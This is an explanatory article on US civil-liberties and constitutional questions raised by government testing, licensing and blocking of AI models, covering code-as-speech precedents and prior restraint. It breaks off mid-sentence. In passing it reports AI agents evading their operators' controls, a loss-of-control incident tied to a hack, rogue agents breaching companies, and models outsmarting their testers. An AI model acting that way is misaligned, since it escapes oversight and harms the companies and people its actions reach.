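# Civil liberties and constitutional limits on monitoring AI models and restricting their release

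## What do governments do to monitor and restrict AI models, and which rights can that affect?

Artificial intelligence models are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data. Governments now test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, ask developers to report on them, and in a few cases have delayed or blocked them. Capability monitoring includes testing, reporting and inspection meant to show what a model can do, especially what harm it could cause. A release restriction delays, forbids or sets conditions on publishing a model or giving people access to it. Both can conflict with constitutional rights, chiefly free speech, privacy and fair procedure. Most of the litigation so far has been in the United States.

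### Weights, access and tests

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good enough to use. The working model consists of these weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine. Nobody writes weights by hand, and hardly anybody can read them. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a group of leading specialists who needed months just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model.

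The leading American laboratories have mostly kept their models' weights on their own servers and sold use of the models over the internet, known as API access. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. The difference matters greatly to regulators because a company that sells API access can look for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

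A model's weights are nearly impossible to interpret, so the practical way to learn what it can do is to test it. One recent test, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the federal government's testing centre for AI. It measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which got about half the questions right, with the best getting about two thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could serve a harmful purpose. Scale withholds the questions because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Withholding them improves the test but makes a score harder for a developer to dispute, which becomes a legal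 problem once permission to release a model depends on the score.

### From a voluntary test to an order to stop

In 2026 the case for government action on AI models rests largely on hacking. Even the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian warning about government overreach, describes this year's releases as the first models capable of advanced cyberattacks. It also mentions a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over it. Officials also worry about chemical and biological weapons, but hacking has already affected companies.

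Voluntary testing is the mildest response. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The safety reason is that a model that finds flaws in software can help hospitals, banks and utilities repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

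Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that by 4 August the White House had finalised its framework for testing AI models, weeks after rogue agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached companies. The White House did not publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) contrasted this with the growing concern about threats. The text was still not public by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as licensing in practice.

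A government can also require developers to publish safety reports that describe what they tested, what they found and what precautions they took. Outsiders then don't have to take a company's word that its model is safe, and people who defend networks can prepare for the attacks the model would make easier. Federal agencies have so far taken only some steps toward this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing, and one recommended step is to notify the government.

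A report is only as reliable as the developer's own tests. That is the argument for audits, in which an outside firm or a government inspector checks the work. The Cato Institute essay notes that some models have outsmarted the people stress-testing them this year, so an outside check is worth having. People disagree about who should do it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

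Know-your-customer rules focus on the people who use a model. They require a provider to identify its customers and check who owns or controls them. A criminal can use a model's hacking skill through an API without having the weights, and the provider needs to know who he is to shut him out. In the summer of 2026, officials went beyond identity checks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. White House offices asked for a limited launch, and the government was to approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to the news outlet SAN, citing a report in *The Guardian*.

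Under a licensing system, developers need a regulator's permission before they can proceed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and identifies three points at which a regulator could require approval: before training, before the weights are released, and before API access opens. Approval comes in advance because a hacking tool can do damage on its first day, and checking open weights after release is too late.

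Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so a delayed review could not block release indefinitely. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a lighter approach. It would have required developers to certify that their models lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or, if they could not, to take precautions against the use of those capabilities. The bill would have affected open-weight developers most,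 because they probably could not have maintained such precautions after release.

The strongest measure is an order to stop providing a model. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Courts can also issue such orders. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an order keeping new OpenAI models out of the state until the company met a list of conditions, including safeguards against automated cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media. Such orders are for emergencies. If a model already in use can break into networks, further testing and reporting will not limit the damage, but withdrawing the model may, provided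 the weights are still on the company's servers.

### Which right each measure may touch

In American law, objections to limits on speech arise under the First Amendment, and objections to searches arise under the Fourth. Claims of unfair procedure arise under the Fifth Amendment when made against the federal government and under the Fourteenth when made against a state.

| Measure | Right it may touch | Where the conflict lies |
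|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Usually none; speech and due process if officials punish a refusal | Whether the developer can really say no |
| Published safety reports | Freedom from compelled speech | A legal duty to publish something the developer would not choose to publish |
| Audits and inspections | Privacy; freedom from unreasonable searches | Officials or their agents examine premises, models and confidential files |
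| Customer checks | Users' privacy | The provider builds a record of who uses the model |
| Licensing | Speech; due process | Permission has to come before release |
| Order to stop | Speech; due process | The developer loses a product, and users lose access, perhaps before anyone has heard them |

The voluntary testing in the top row may not be fully voluntary. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato sees this as a possible case of jawboning, or informal official pressure, though Cato is an advocate and its reading rests on one official's remark. If the government can block a company's product because the company refused a test, the test is not really voluntary, and the objections to licensing start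 to apply to it.

Licensing draws the most criticism because it can amount to a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it occurs, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher nonetheless expect a licensing scheme for models to survive if it has proper procedural safeguards. Procedural due process requires notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond, before or soon after the state takes away liberty or property. Mark and Scher rate the due-process risk as negligible, though they want lawmakers to specify what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop its model and when it begins. Their confidence should be discounted somewhat, because the notice for the same research, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point outside the supervising team's expertise.

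### Three levels of scrutiny

When someone challenges a law on free-speech grounds, the court first decides how strong a justification the government needs. The Supreme Court set out the three possible standards in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target protected speech because of its content, which means the government must pursue a compelling aim by the least restrictive means. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending "indecent" material to minors online because the ban also suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to receive.

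Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a law must serve an important aim and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test and upheld an Act that would close a video platform with more than 170 million American users unless its Chinese parent gave up control. The government wanted to keep users' personal data from China, regardless of what their videos were about, and the justices gave substantial respect to its judgment on national security.

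Courts apply rational basis review to laws that restrict only unprotected speech. Such a law needs just a legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to that aim. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court applied this standard and upheld the conviction of a man who had sold a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old.

The choice among the three standards often decides the case, as *Paxton* illustrates. The ruling's official summary describes strict scrutiny as "almost always fatal in fact". Texas had required pornographic websites to verify that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, finding among other things that filtering software on children's devices would be less restrictive. The appeals court applied rational basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court held that both had used the wrong standard, applied intermediate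 scrutiny, and upheld the law by six votes to three.

For AI models, the level of scrutiny is open to argument because both sides can describe the same rule differently. The government would describe a ban on releasing a model that explains how to build a biological weapon as a rule about a dangerous tool, while the developer would call it a rule about what a model may tell people. The Lawfare essay takes the government's side and argues for intermediate scrutiny at most, because such a ban concerns what the weights do. It also accepts that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Precedent gives only loose guidance on the cases in between. When a law mainly regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational basis review (Congressional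 Research Service, 2025). In the TikTok case, the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

Courts use other tests, not these levels, to judge objections to a warrantless inspection or the lack of a hearing.

### Whom the Constitution binds, and whom it protects

All these claims can be brought only against a government. The Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". Two film-makers had sued the private corporation that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels, alleging that it had punished them for the views in their film. They lost because the corporation was not a state actor. A private laboratory therefore violates no one's constitutional rights when it keeps its weights secret, postpones a model or turns a customer away, though the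 customer may have a remedy under a contract.

A private company can count as a state actor only in narrow cases: when the government compels the act in question, when the government and the company are closely entwined in carrying it out, or when the government has given the company a public function. Officials' customer-by-customer approval of access to GPT-5.6 comes close to compulsion, and an applicant they rejected would have a stronger complaint against the officials than against OpenAI.

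Developers are the first group with grounds to object, since the rules affect their products, premises and confidential files. They may also have speech claims. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and shaping its guardrails are editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. Researchers have a stronger claim when a rule applies to their publications because, as Mark and Scher point out, broad precedent protects academic freedom. A rule that made AI research secret would therefore meet more resistance than a rule about a commercial product.

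Users have an interest in their privacy and in the tools they write with, although courts may give it less weight. Two groups of users and creators sued alongside TikTok, even though the Act did not regulate them, and lost with the company. People who want to receive information have a separate claim. Barthold relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect a person's right to encounter ideas whatever their source, so the argument does not require showing that a machine can speak. The Lawfare essay expresses doubts about treating a model's output as speech but accepts that listeners' rights may call for some judicial review. Mark and Scher expect American law to protect what people create with language models but not to recognise separate speech rights for the models themselves.

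## Is an AI model a form of speech?

American law has not settled whether an AI model is a form of speech. Vagle says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but would include free-speech safeguards in any licensing scheme for them either way. The nearest precedents concern ordinary computer code. The judges' holdings were narrower than "code is speech", the summary software developers like to use, and the judges disagreed about code whose main function is to make a machine do something.

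The slogan also conflates two legal questions. A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the court then asks whether the government can justify its restriction, normally under strict or intermediate scrutiny. A developer can therefore win on coverage and still lose the case. If the First Amendment does not cover the activity, the government usually needs only a rational basis for the restriction.

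### Encryption and DVDs

The slogan "code is speech" comes from three cases from around 2000. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) reviewed these cases and found that they differ more than people assume.

In the 1990s the federal government controlled the export of encryption software much as it controlled the export of weapons. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as an academic paper and as source code. Source code is program text that programmers can read, which another program must translate into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The State Department refused permission for the paper and the code, and Bernstein sued.

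The federal trial court ruled for him, holding that the paper and the source code were both speech and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judge likened source code to mathematical and musical notation and also reasoned that object code was a language. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) considers the object code reasoning a mistake.

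In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. The government argued that it was regulating what the software did. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to analyse as well as for computers to run, citing evidence that cryptographers use it to state hypotheses exactly and let colleagues check them. The majority expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of anyone expressing ideas in that form. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code "a building tool".

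The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 panel opinion in Bernstein's favor when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the case became moot before the rehearing. The opinion therefore binds no court, though judges still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, went further than the Ninth. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, and it did not ask whether anyone had used Junger's code that way. The judges compared code to musical scores, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They considered the code's function only afterwards, as a reason to apply intermediate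 scrutiny, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied the analysis and reached a result in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted the source code and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright statute that bans distributing such tools. The court looked at who was communicating with whom. It reasoned that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that what a programmer conveys to an ordinary user of the program sometimes is. It presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when one programmer shares them with another, since a person can learn something from either.

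The court still ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because the ban concerned the program's ability to make a computer decrypt DVDs, not the ideas the code also conveyed.

### Files for printing guns

The next long dispute over code concerned guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department, citing export controls, told it to take files offline. The Fifth Circuit declined to suspend those controls in 2016, without deciding whether the files were speech, and the two sides later settled. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal post, recounts that New Jersey then made it a crime, in 2018, to send unlicensed residents digital files that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts.

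On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company. Krause, writing for the panel, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Whoever claims the protection must show that the use of the code at issue communicates ideas. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because composing or playing music always expresses something, whereas code can carry out a task without any message. She pointed out that a ban on distributing ransomware does not become unconstitutional merely because ransomware is code.

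Judges applying her opinion consider five things: the code's technical nature, including whether it is source or object code; how people use it; who is communicating through it and with whom; its purposes; and what, if anything, it communicates.

The panel did not hold that gun files fall outside the First Amendment. The company's complaint listed files ranging from printer-ready designs to plain-text notes on gun laws, but it did not explain which files the statute banned or what ideas the banned ones conveyed. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add these facts, and they declined. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code if judges find the code expressive. An AI developer that sues in the Third Circuit will therefore need evidence about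 who reads its files and what they learn from them.

The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) presents the conflict between the appeals courts as a disagreement about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit considers function when it chooses the level of scrutiny, after it has found that the First Amendment covers the code. The Third Circuit considers function before deciding coverage, and requires extra proof that the code is expressive because it is functional. By late September the Supreme Court had told New Jersey to respond, a step that comes before the justices decide whether to hear a case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond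 in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

AI developers have a stake in the outcome. Defense Distributed describes its design files as "mere information stores" that produce nothing until someone adds software, hardware, materials and judgment. Model weights also do nothing until software runs them. If the justices adopted the Sixth Circuit's approach, developers could more easily show that the First Amendment covers weights, but courts would probably then apply intermediate scrutiny, the standard under which Corley lost.

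### Does a weights file express anything?

A weights file is harder to defend as speech than source code is, because people cannot read it. Rozenshtein illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who knows a little Python, a common programming language, can follow the code that creates the model, but even a skilled engineer can't find any meaning in the resulting numbers, and a real model has billions of them. People load weights into a computer to apply the model to whatever a user types, rather than sending them to each other to explain an idea. Rozenshtein accepts that no sharp line separates speech from function, but he thinks weights are clearly on the functional side.

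He also considers the objection that weights are scientific data, a kind of compressed record of the model's training text. He replies that even if the Constitution protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by analogy to a skyscraper. The building's plans convey ideas among architects and engineers, and its appearance may express something to the city, but the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and foundations. They concede that critics may find function and expression harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce language. They would protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them, discuss them and study them in graduate courses.

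Rozenshtein compares weights with object code, as do Mark and Scher, and all three overstate the precedent against protecting object code. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it, but the panel left that question open. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided repeating the *Bernstein* trial judge's holding on object code, but the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when programmers share it with each other. Their conclusion about weights may still be right, since weights are if anything harder to read than object code.

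The Third Circuit's five considerations also mostly count against treating weights as speech. The file consists of numbers that people use to make a machine work, and a human reader can learn almost nothing from it. A developer's best evidence would probably be the researchers who analyze published weights to learn how models work, since under *Corley*, code that programmers share with each other is presumed to be covered. The legal scholar Orin Kerr anticipated this kind of argument in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, arguing that handing someone a padlock is the best way to show him how it works, but padlocks are not speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make an object speech, every object would be speech.

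*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view, though only for language models. Paradis distinguishes algorithms, the instructions that a computer carries out, from the data they operate on. He argues that weights are data, and that a language model's weights encode a representation of a huge body of human speech. People decide what goes into that body of text and how much each part counts. Copyright law protects a compiler's selection and arrangement even when nobody owns the individual items, and the Supreme Court has long protected editorial judgment. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, design or distribution of language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. He would give a model of protein folding or of the game Go only the protection that scientific data receives.

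Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read a model's weights by comparing them to the etchings on a compact disc, which nobody can read either. Almost all electronic speech needs decoding. He also points out that the First Amendment protects music, which has no literal meaning. He adds that a model can carry a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on transcripts from its rival MSNBC.

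The compact disc is a weak comparison for a language model. A disc plays back the song the musician recorded, so a judge can say what it expresses and who expressed it. A language model produces sentences that nobody recorded, including contradictory answers to the same question. Paradis admits that models abstract their data much further and don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but he finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes these differences matter.

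Paradis's argument about editorial judgment is stronger, though it fits some laws better than others. A rule forbidding developers to train on criticism of the government would directly restrict an editorial choice. A rule requiring a hacking test before developers published a model's weights would still let them train on any text they chose. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to both rules if they targeted the model itself, but he adds that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

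Paradis also reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. They would protect algorithms and leave weights unprotected, while he would give weights the strongest protection and algorithms a weaker one. For algorithms, he relies on cases about instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing, in which appeals courts applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher focus on whether engineers can read and discuss the material. The Third Circuit's questions about audience and use are closer to their approach, but no binding decision on AI supports either ranking.

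Even Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a developer might publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would cover that act, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. The second, wider exception concerns users. The government cannot ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech, because players have rights in the game itself, and users may have similar rights in a model. Rozenshtein thinks this exception rarely helps people who want weights, since most users reach models over the internet. His argument works only while such access stays open, and it does little for someone who wants to run a model privately or alter it.

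### What the Supreme Court's platform cases add

The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI models, but two recent decisions about social media are relevant to these arguments. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and arranges other people's speech, even if it uses algorithms to apply its standards to enormous numbers of posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis of what the laws covered.

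Paradis relies on this reasoning when he asks why a company that speaks by arranging other people's posts would stop speaking when it encodes other people's writing in a model. One answer is that a platform's readers see the posts it chose, while a chatbot's user sees new sentences and never the training text. The Court's majority also did not address feeds that respond only to a user's own behaviour, and Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI tool. The majority did not decide that strict scrutiny applies to rules on moderation, so even if courts fully accepted the analogy, that would not establish the standard Paradis wants.

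*Moody* better supports a narrower claim about a model's guardrails. A developer may write down the values it wants a model to follow and train the model to apply them. Publishing that document is speech on any view. The model's refusals resemble a platform's moderation decisions because both carry out standards that people wrote. An order to change those standards because officials disliked the views in them would raise a serious First Amendment objection. But this does not make the whole weights file expression, just as a printing press does not become speech because its owner has political aims.

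*TikTok v. Garland* helps the government more. A judge in a case about an AI model could do as the justices did, assuming that the First Amendment applies and using intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether model weights are speech. The decision would most weaken Paradis's argument, because the Court refused to apply strict scrutiny to a law that threatened a service where a vast number of people spoke.

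The government's reasons mattered a great deal in that case. It wanted to protect personal data and to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw. The second reason looks much more like a concern about content. The Court upheld the law based on the data concern, which it considered neutral, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but questioned whether the law was neutral. By this standard, a government that restricts a model because it can break into networks would have a fairly neutral reason. If officials also complained about the model's political answers, they would invite strict scrutiny.

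The case helps the government less when it restricts an American developer, because the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and gave weight to a foreign adversary's control over the platform. The decision also counts somewhat against the view that a product's technical function settles whether the First Amendment applies. The law regulated who could own and control a company, which is not speech, but the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied and tested the law under it.

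### Outputs and the right to receive them

The argument that AI is speech seems easiest to make when a model produces words. The blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* takes this argument furthest, claiming that AI output is speech and that almost all regulation of AI is therefore illegal. A reader replied that most AI rules concern conduct, such as safety testing and data retention, which can be regulated even if it eventually leads to text. The reader's argument is stronger. *Corley* shows that the government may restrict what a program does even when the program also conveys ideas, and even the blog post predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government.

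Mark and Scher argue, more modestly, that someone who uses a language model to write a pamphlet speaks through the model, much as a corporation speaks through the political advertising it pays for, which the Supreme Court protected in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Users have less control over a model than a painter has over a paintbrush, and they may have even less over future systems. But Mark and Scher doubt that a court would deny users protection because the tool was unpredictable. They leave open whether a model acting largely on its own could count as a speaker.

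*Intentionally Unintentional: GenAI Exceptionalism and the First Amendment* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that AI models' outputs are not speech, because speech requires someone who means to communicate and a model has no intentions. The paper concludes that users have no right to receive the outputs, because they are not speech.

That last step is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decisions on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Mark and Scher cite, adds that readers have a right to read the words of dead people. Barthold's TechFreedom paper bases its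 argument for public access to AI outputs on these decisions.

The precedents do not settle the question, because a human chose the words in each case. Mark and Scher compare the problem to a tree falling in a forest, where the crash does not become speech just because someone hears it. A chatbot's developer shapes the model in advance and the user asks the question, but neither composes the reply. The argument for a listener's right is therefore strongest when the user closely directs the output, or when the developer has trained the model to take a particular position.

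*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida allowed the chatbot company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a judge can let a company invoke its listeners' rights and still require it to prove that the output is speech.

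Some safety rules would be constitutional even if model outputs were protected speech. Paradis, who wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to rules on models, thinks existing doctrine would support banning AI systems from generating instructions for drug manufacture or contract killing. The speech argument is even weaker when an AI agent breaks into a network, because the break-in is an act, regardless of what text the model produced along the way.

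### One model in four forms

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The laboratory describes its method in a research paper, posts the training code, publishes the model's weights and offers the model through an API. The government, fearing attacks on hospitals and banks, bans each of the four in turn.

| Form | Who would call it speech | Scrutiny that would follow |
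|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Everyone in this debate; the *Bernstein* trial court held as much | Strict, because the ban targets what the paper tells its readers |
| Training code | The *Junger* court and Mark and Scher; Krause if the evidence shows that programmers communicate with it | Intermediate, as in *Junger* and *Corley* |
| Weights file | Paradis; generally not Rozenshtein or Mark and Scher | Strict for Paradis; rational basis for the others; intermediate if a court assumes coverage, as in *TikTok* |
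| API | Barthold, for the sake of the people who receive the outputs; Mark and Scher when a person directs the output; not Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison | Intermediate if the ban targets hacking ability; strict if it targets topics or opinions; rational basis if outputs are not speech |

The government would find the ban on the paper hardest to defend. The laboratory's commercial motive might weaken its claim slightly, since Mark and Scher think courts may protect commercial research less firmly than academic work. The laboratory also has a good claim for the training code if it posts the code with explanations so that other engineers can test and criticise it, as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. If it posts only a file that nobody reads before running, its claim would be weaker in the Third Circuit than in the Sixth.

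Commentators disagree most about whether a model's weights are speech. A cautious judge would probably assume that the First Amendment covers them and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need evidence that the model can break into networks and that the ban does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It would have a good chance of defending a ban on that one model's weights, since nobody can recall weights after release. A ban on all open-weight models, including those that can barely write a working program, would be much harder to justify.

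With the API, the laboratory keeps control of the model and can refuse dangerous requests. If the government closed the whole service, users could point out that it had also stopped a great deal of lawful writing and programming, and that an order to block hacking requests might have been enough. The government would have to explain why that narrower order would not have worked, perhaps by showing that users could easily get around the block. It would have a stronger case for a rule that forbade the laboratory to let its model enter other people's computers without permission, because such a rule restricts what the model does, not what it tells users.

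## When may a government or a court block a model before release?

If a court accepts that an AI model, or a research paper about one, is at least partly speech, a government that keeps it from the public is imposing a prior restraint, and American judges start with a presumption against those. A direct ban on publication, often in the form of a court order, almost always fails. Mark and Scher call this a "classic" prior restraint. A licensing scheme, which they call an "administrative" prior restraint, has a better chance of surviving if its rules limit officials' discretion and bring disputes before a judge quickly. A government that wants to hold back a dangerous model therefore has good reason to build a licensing scheme.

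### Newspapers and state secrets

The presumption against prior restraint dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the 1920s Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of colluding with gangsters and printed a lot of antisemitic abuse. A judge shut it down under a Minnesota statute that let courts close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four. Officials could sue the paper for libel, but the state could not block future issues because past ones had offended. The majority left room for exceptional cases, such as a wartime report that gave the sailing dates of troopships.

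Forty years later the government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, it held that the government bore a "heavy burden" of justification and had not met it. All nine justices wrote separately. The test that lawyers now quote comes from Justice Stewart, who voted against the injunction because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher attribute these words to the Court's joint opinion, but only Justice White joined Stewart's, so the test has less authority than their paper suggests.

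Several justices also gave weight to the lack of any statute authorising the injunction, and Justice Marshall pointed out that Congress had rejected proposals for such powers. The same objection could arise over AI. The advocacy group Protect Democracy claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration set up its review of new models without legislation or any other legal authority. If that is right, a developer whose release the government blocked could argue that no statute authorised the block, as well as relying on the presumption against prior restraint.

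### The hydrogen-bomb article

One judge did find an article dangerous enough to block before publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret" by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance. Morland had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that official secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check material for accuracy. The department replied that the material contained secret data and asked the editors to leave the data out. They refused, and the government sued.

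The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which controls "Restricted Data", meaning all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document. The Act also lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb on 26 March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous industrial resources, but he accepted that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those papers described events 3 to 20 years old, the government had never explained convincingly how they would damage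 national security, and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He compared the article's technical details to the troop movements in *Near* and concluded that publishing them would meet Stewart's test.

Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe a cherished right, while wrongly letting it publish might open the way to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to exercise. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone can make the same argument about AI research, though Warren was dealing with a weapon whose effects nobody disputed. The argument's weakness in both cases is that a large enough imagined disaster would justify suppressing almost anything.

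The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, other people worked out much the same information. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, explained the bomb's principles in a letter to a senator, and the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction. The only decision about born-secret information therefore comes from one trial judge and binds no other court.

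An injunction of this kind restrains only the people the government sues. Hansen needed to understand nuclear physics to defeat the injunction against *The Progressive*, but someone with a copy of a model's weights would only have to upload the file.

### Permits for films, shops and rallies

The Supreme Court developed its rules for licensing schemes in cases about cinemas. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore theatre without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court threw out his conviction. Under Maryland's system, an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start a lawsuit, persuade a judge and wait for as long as the courts took, and many would have given up. The Court required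 three safeguards:
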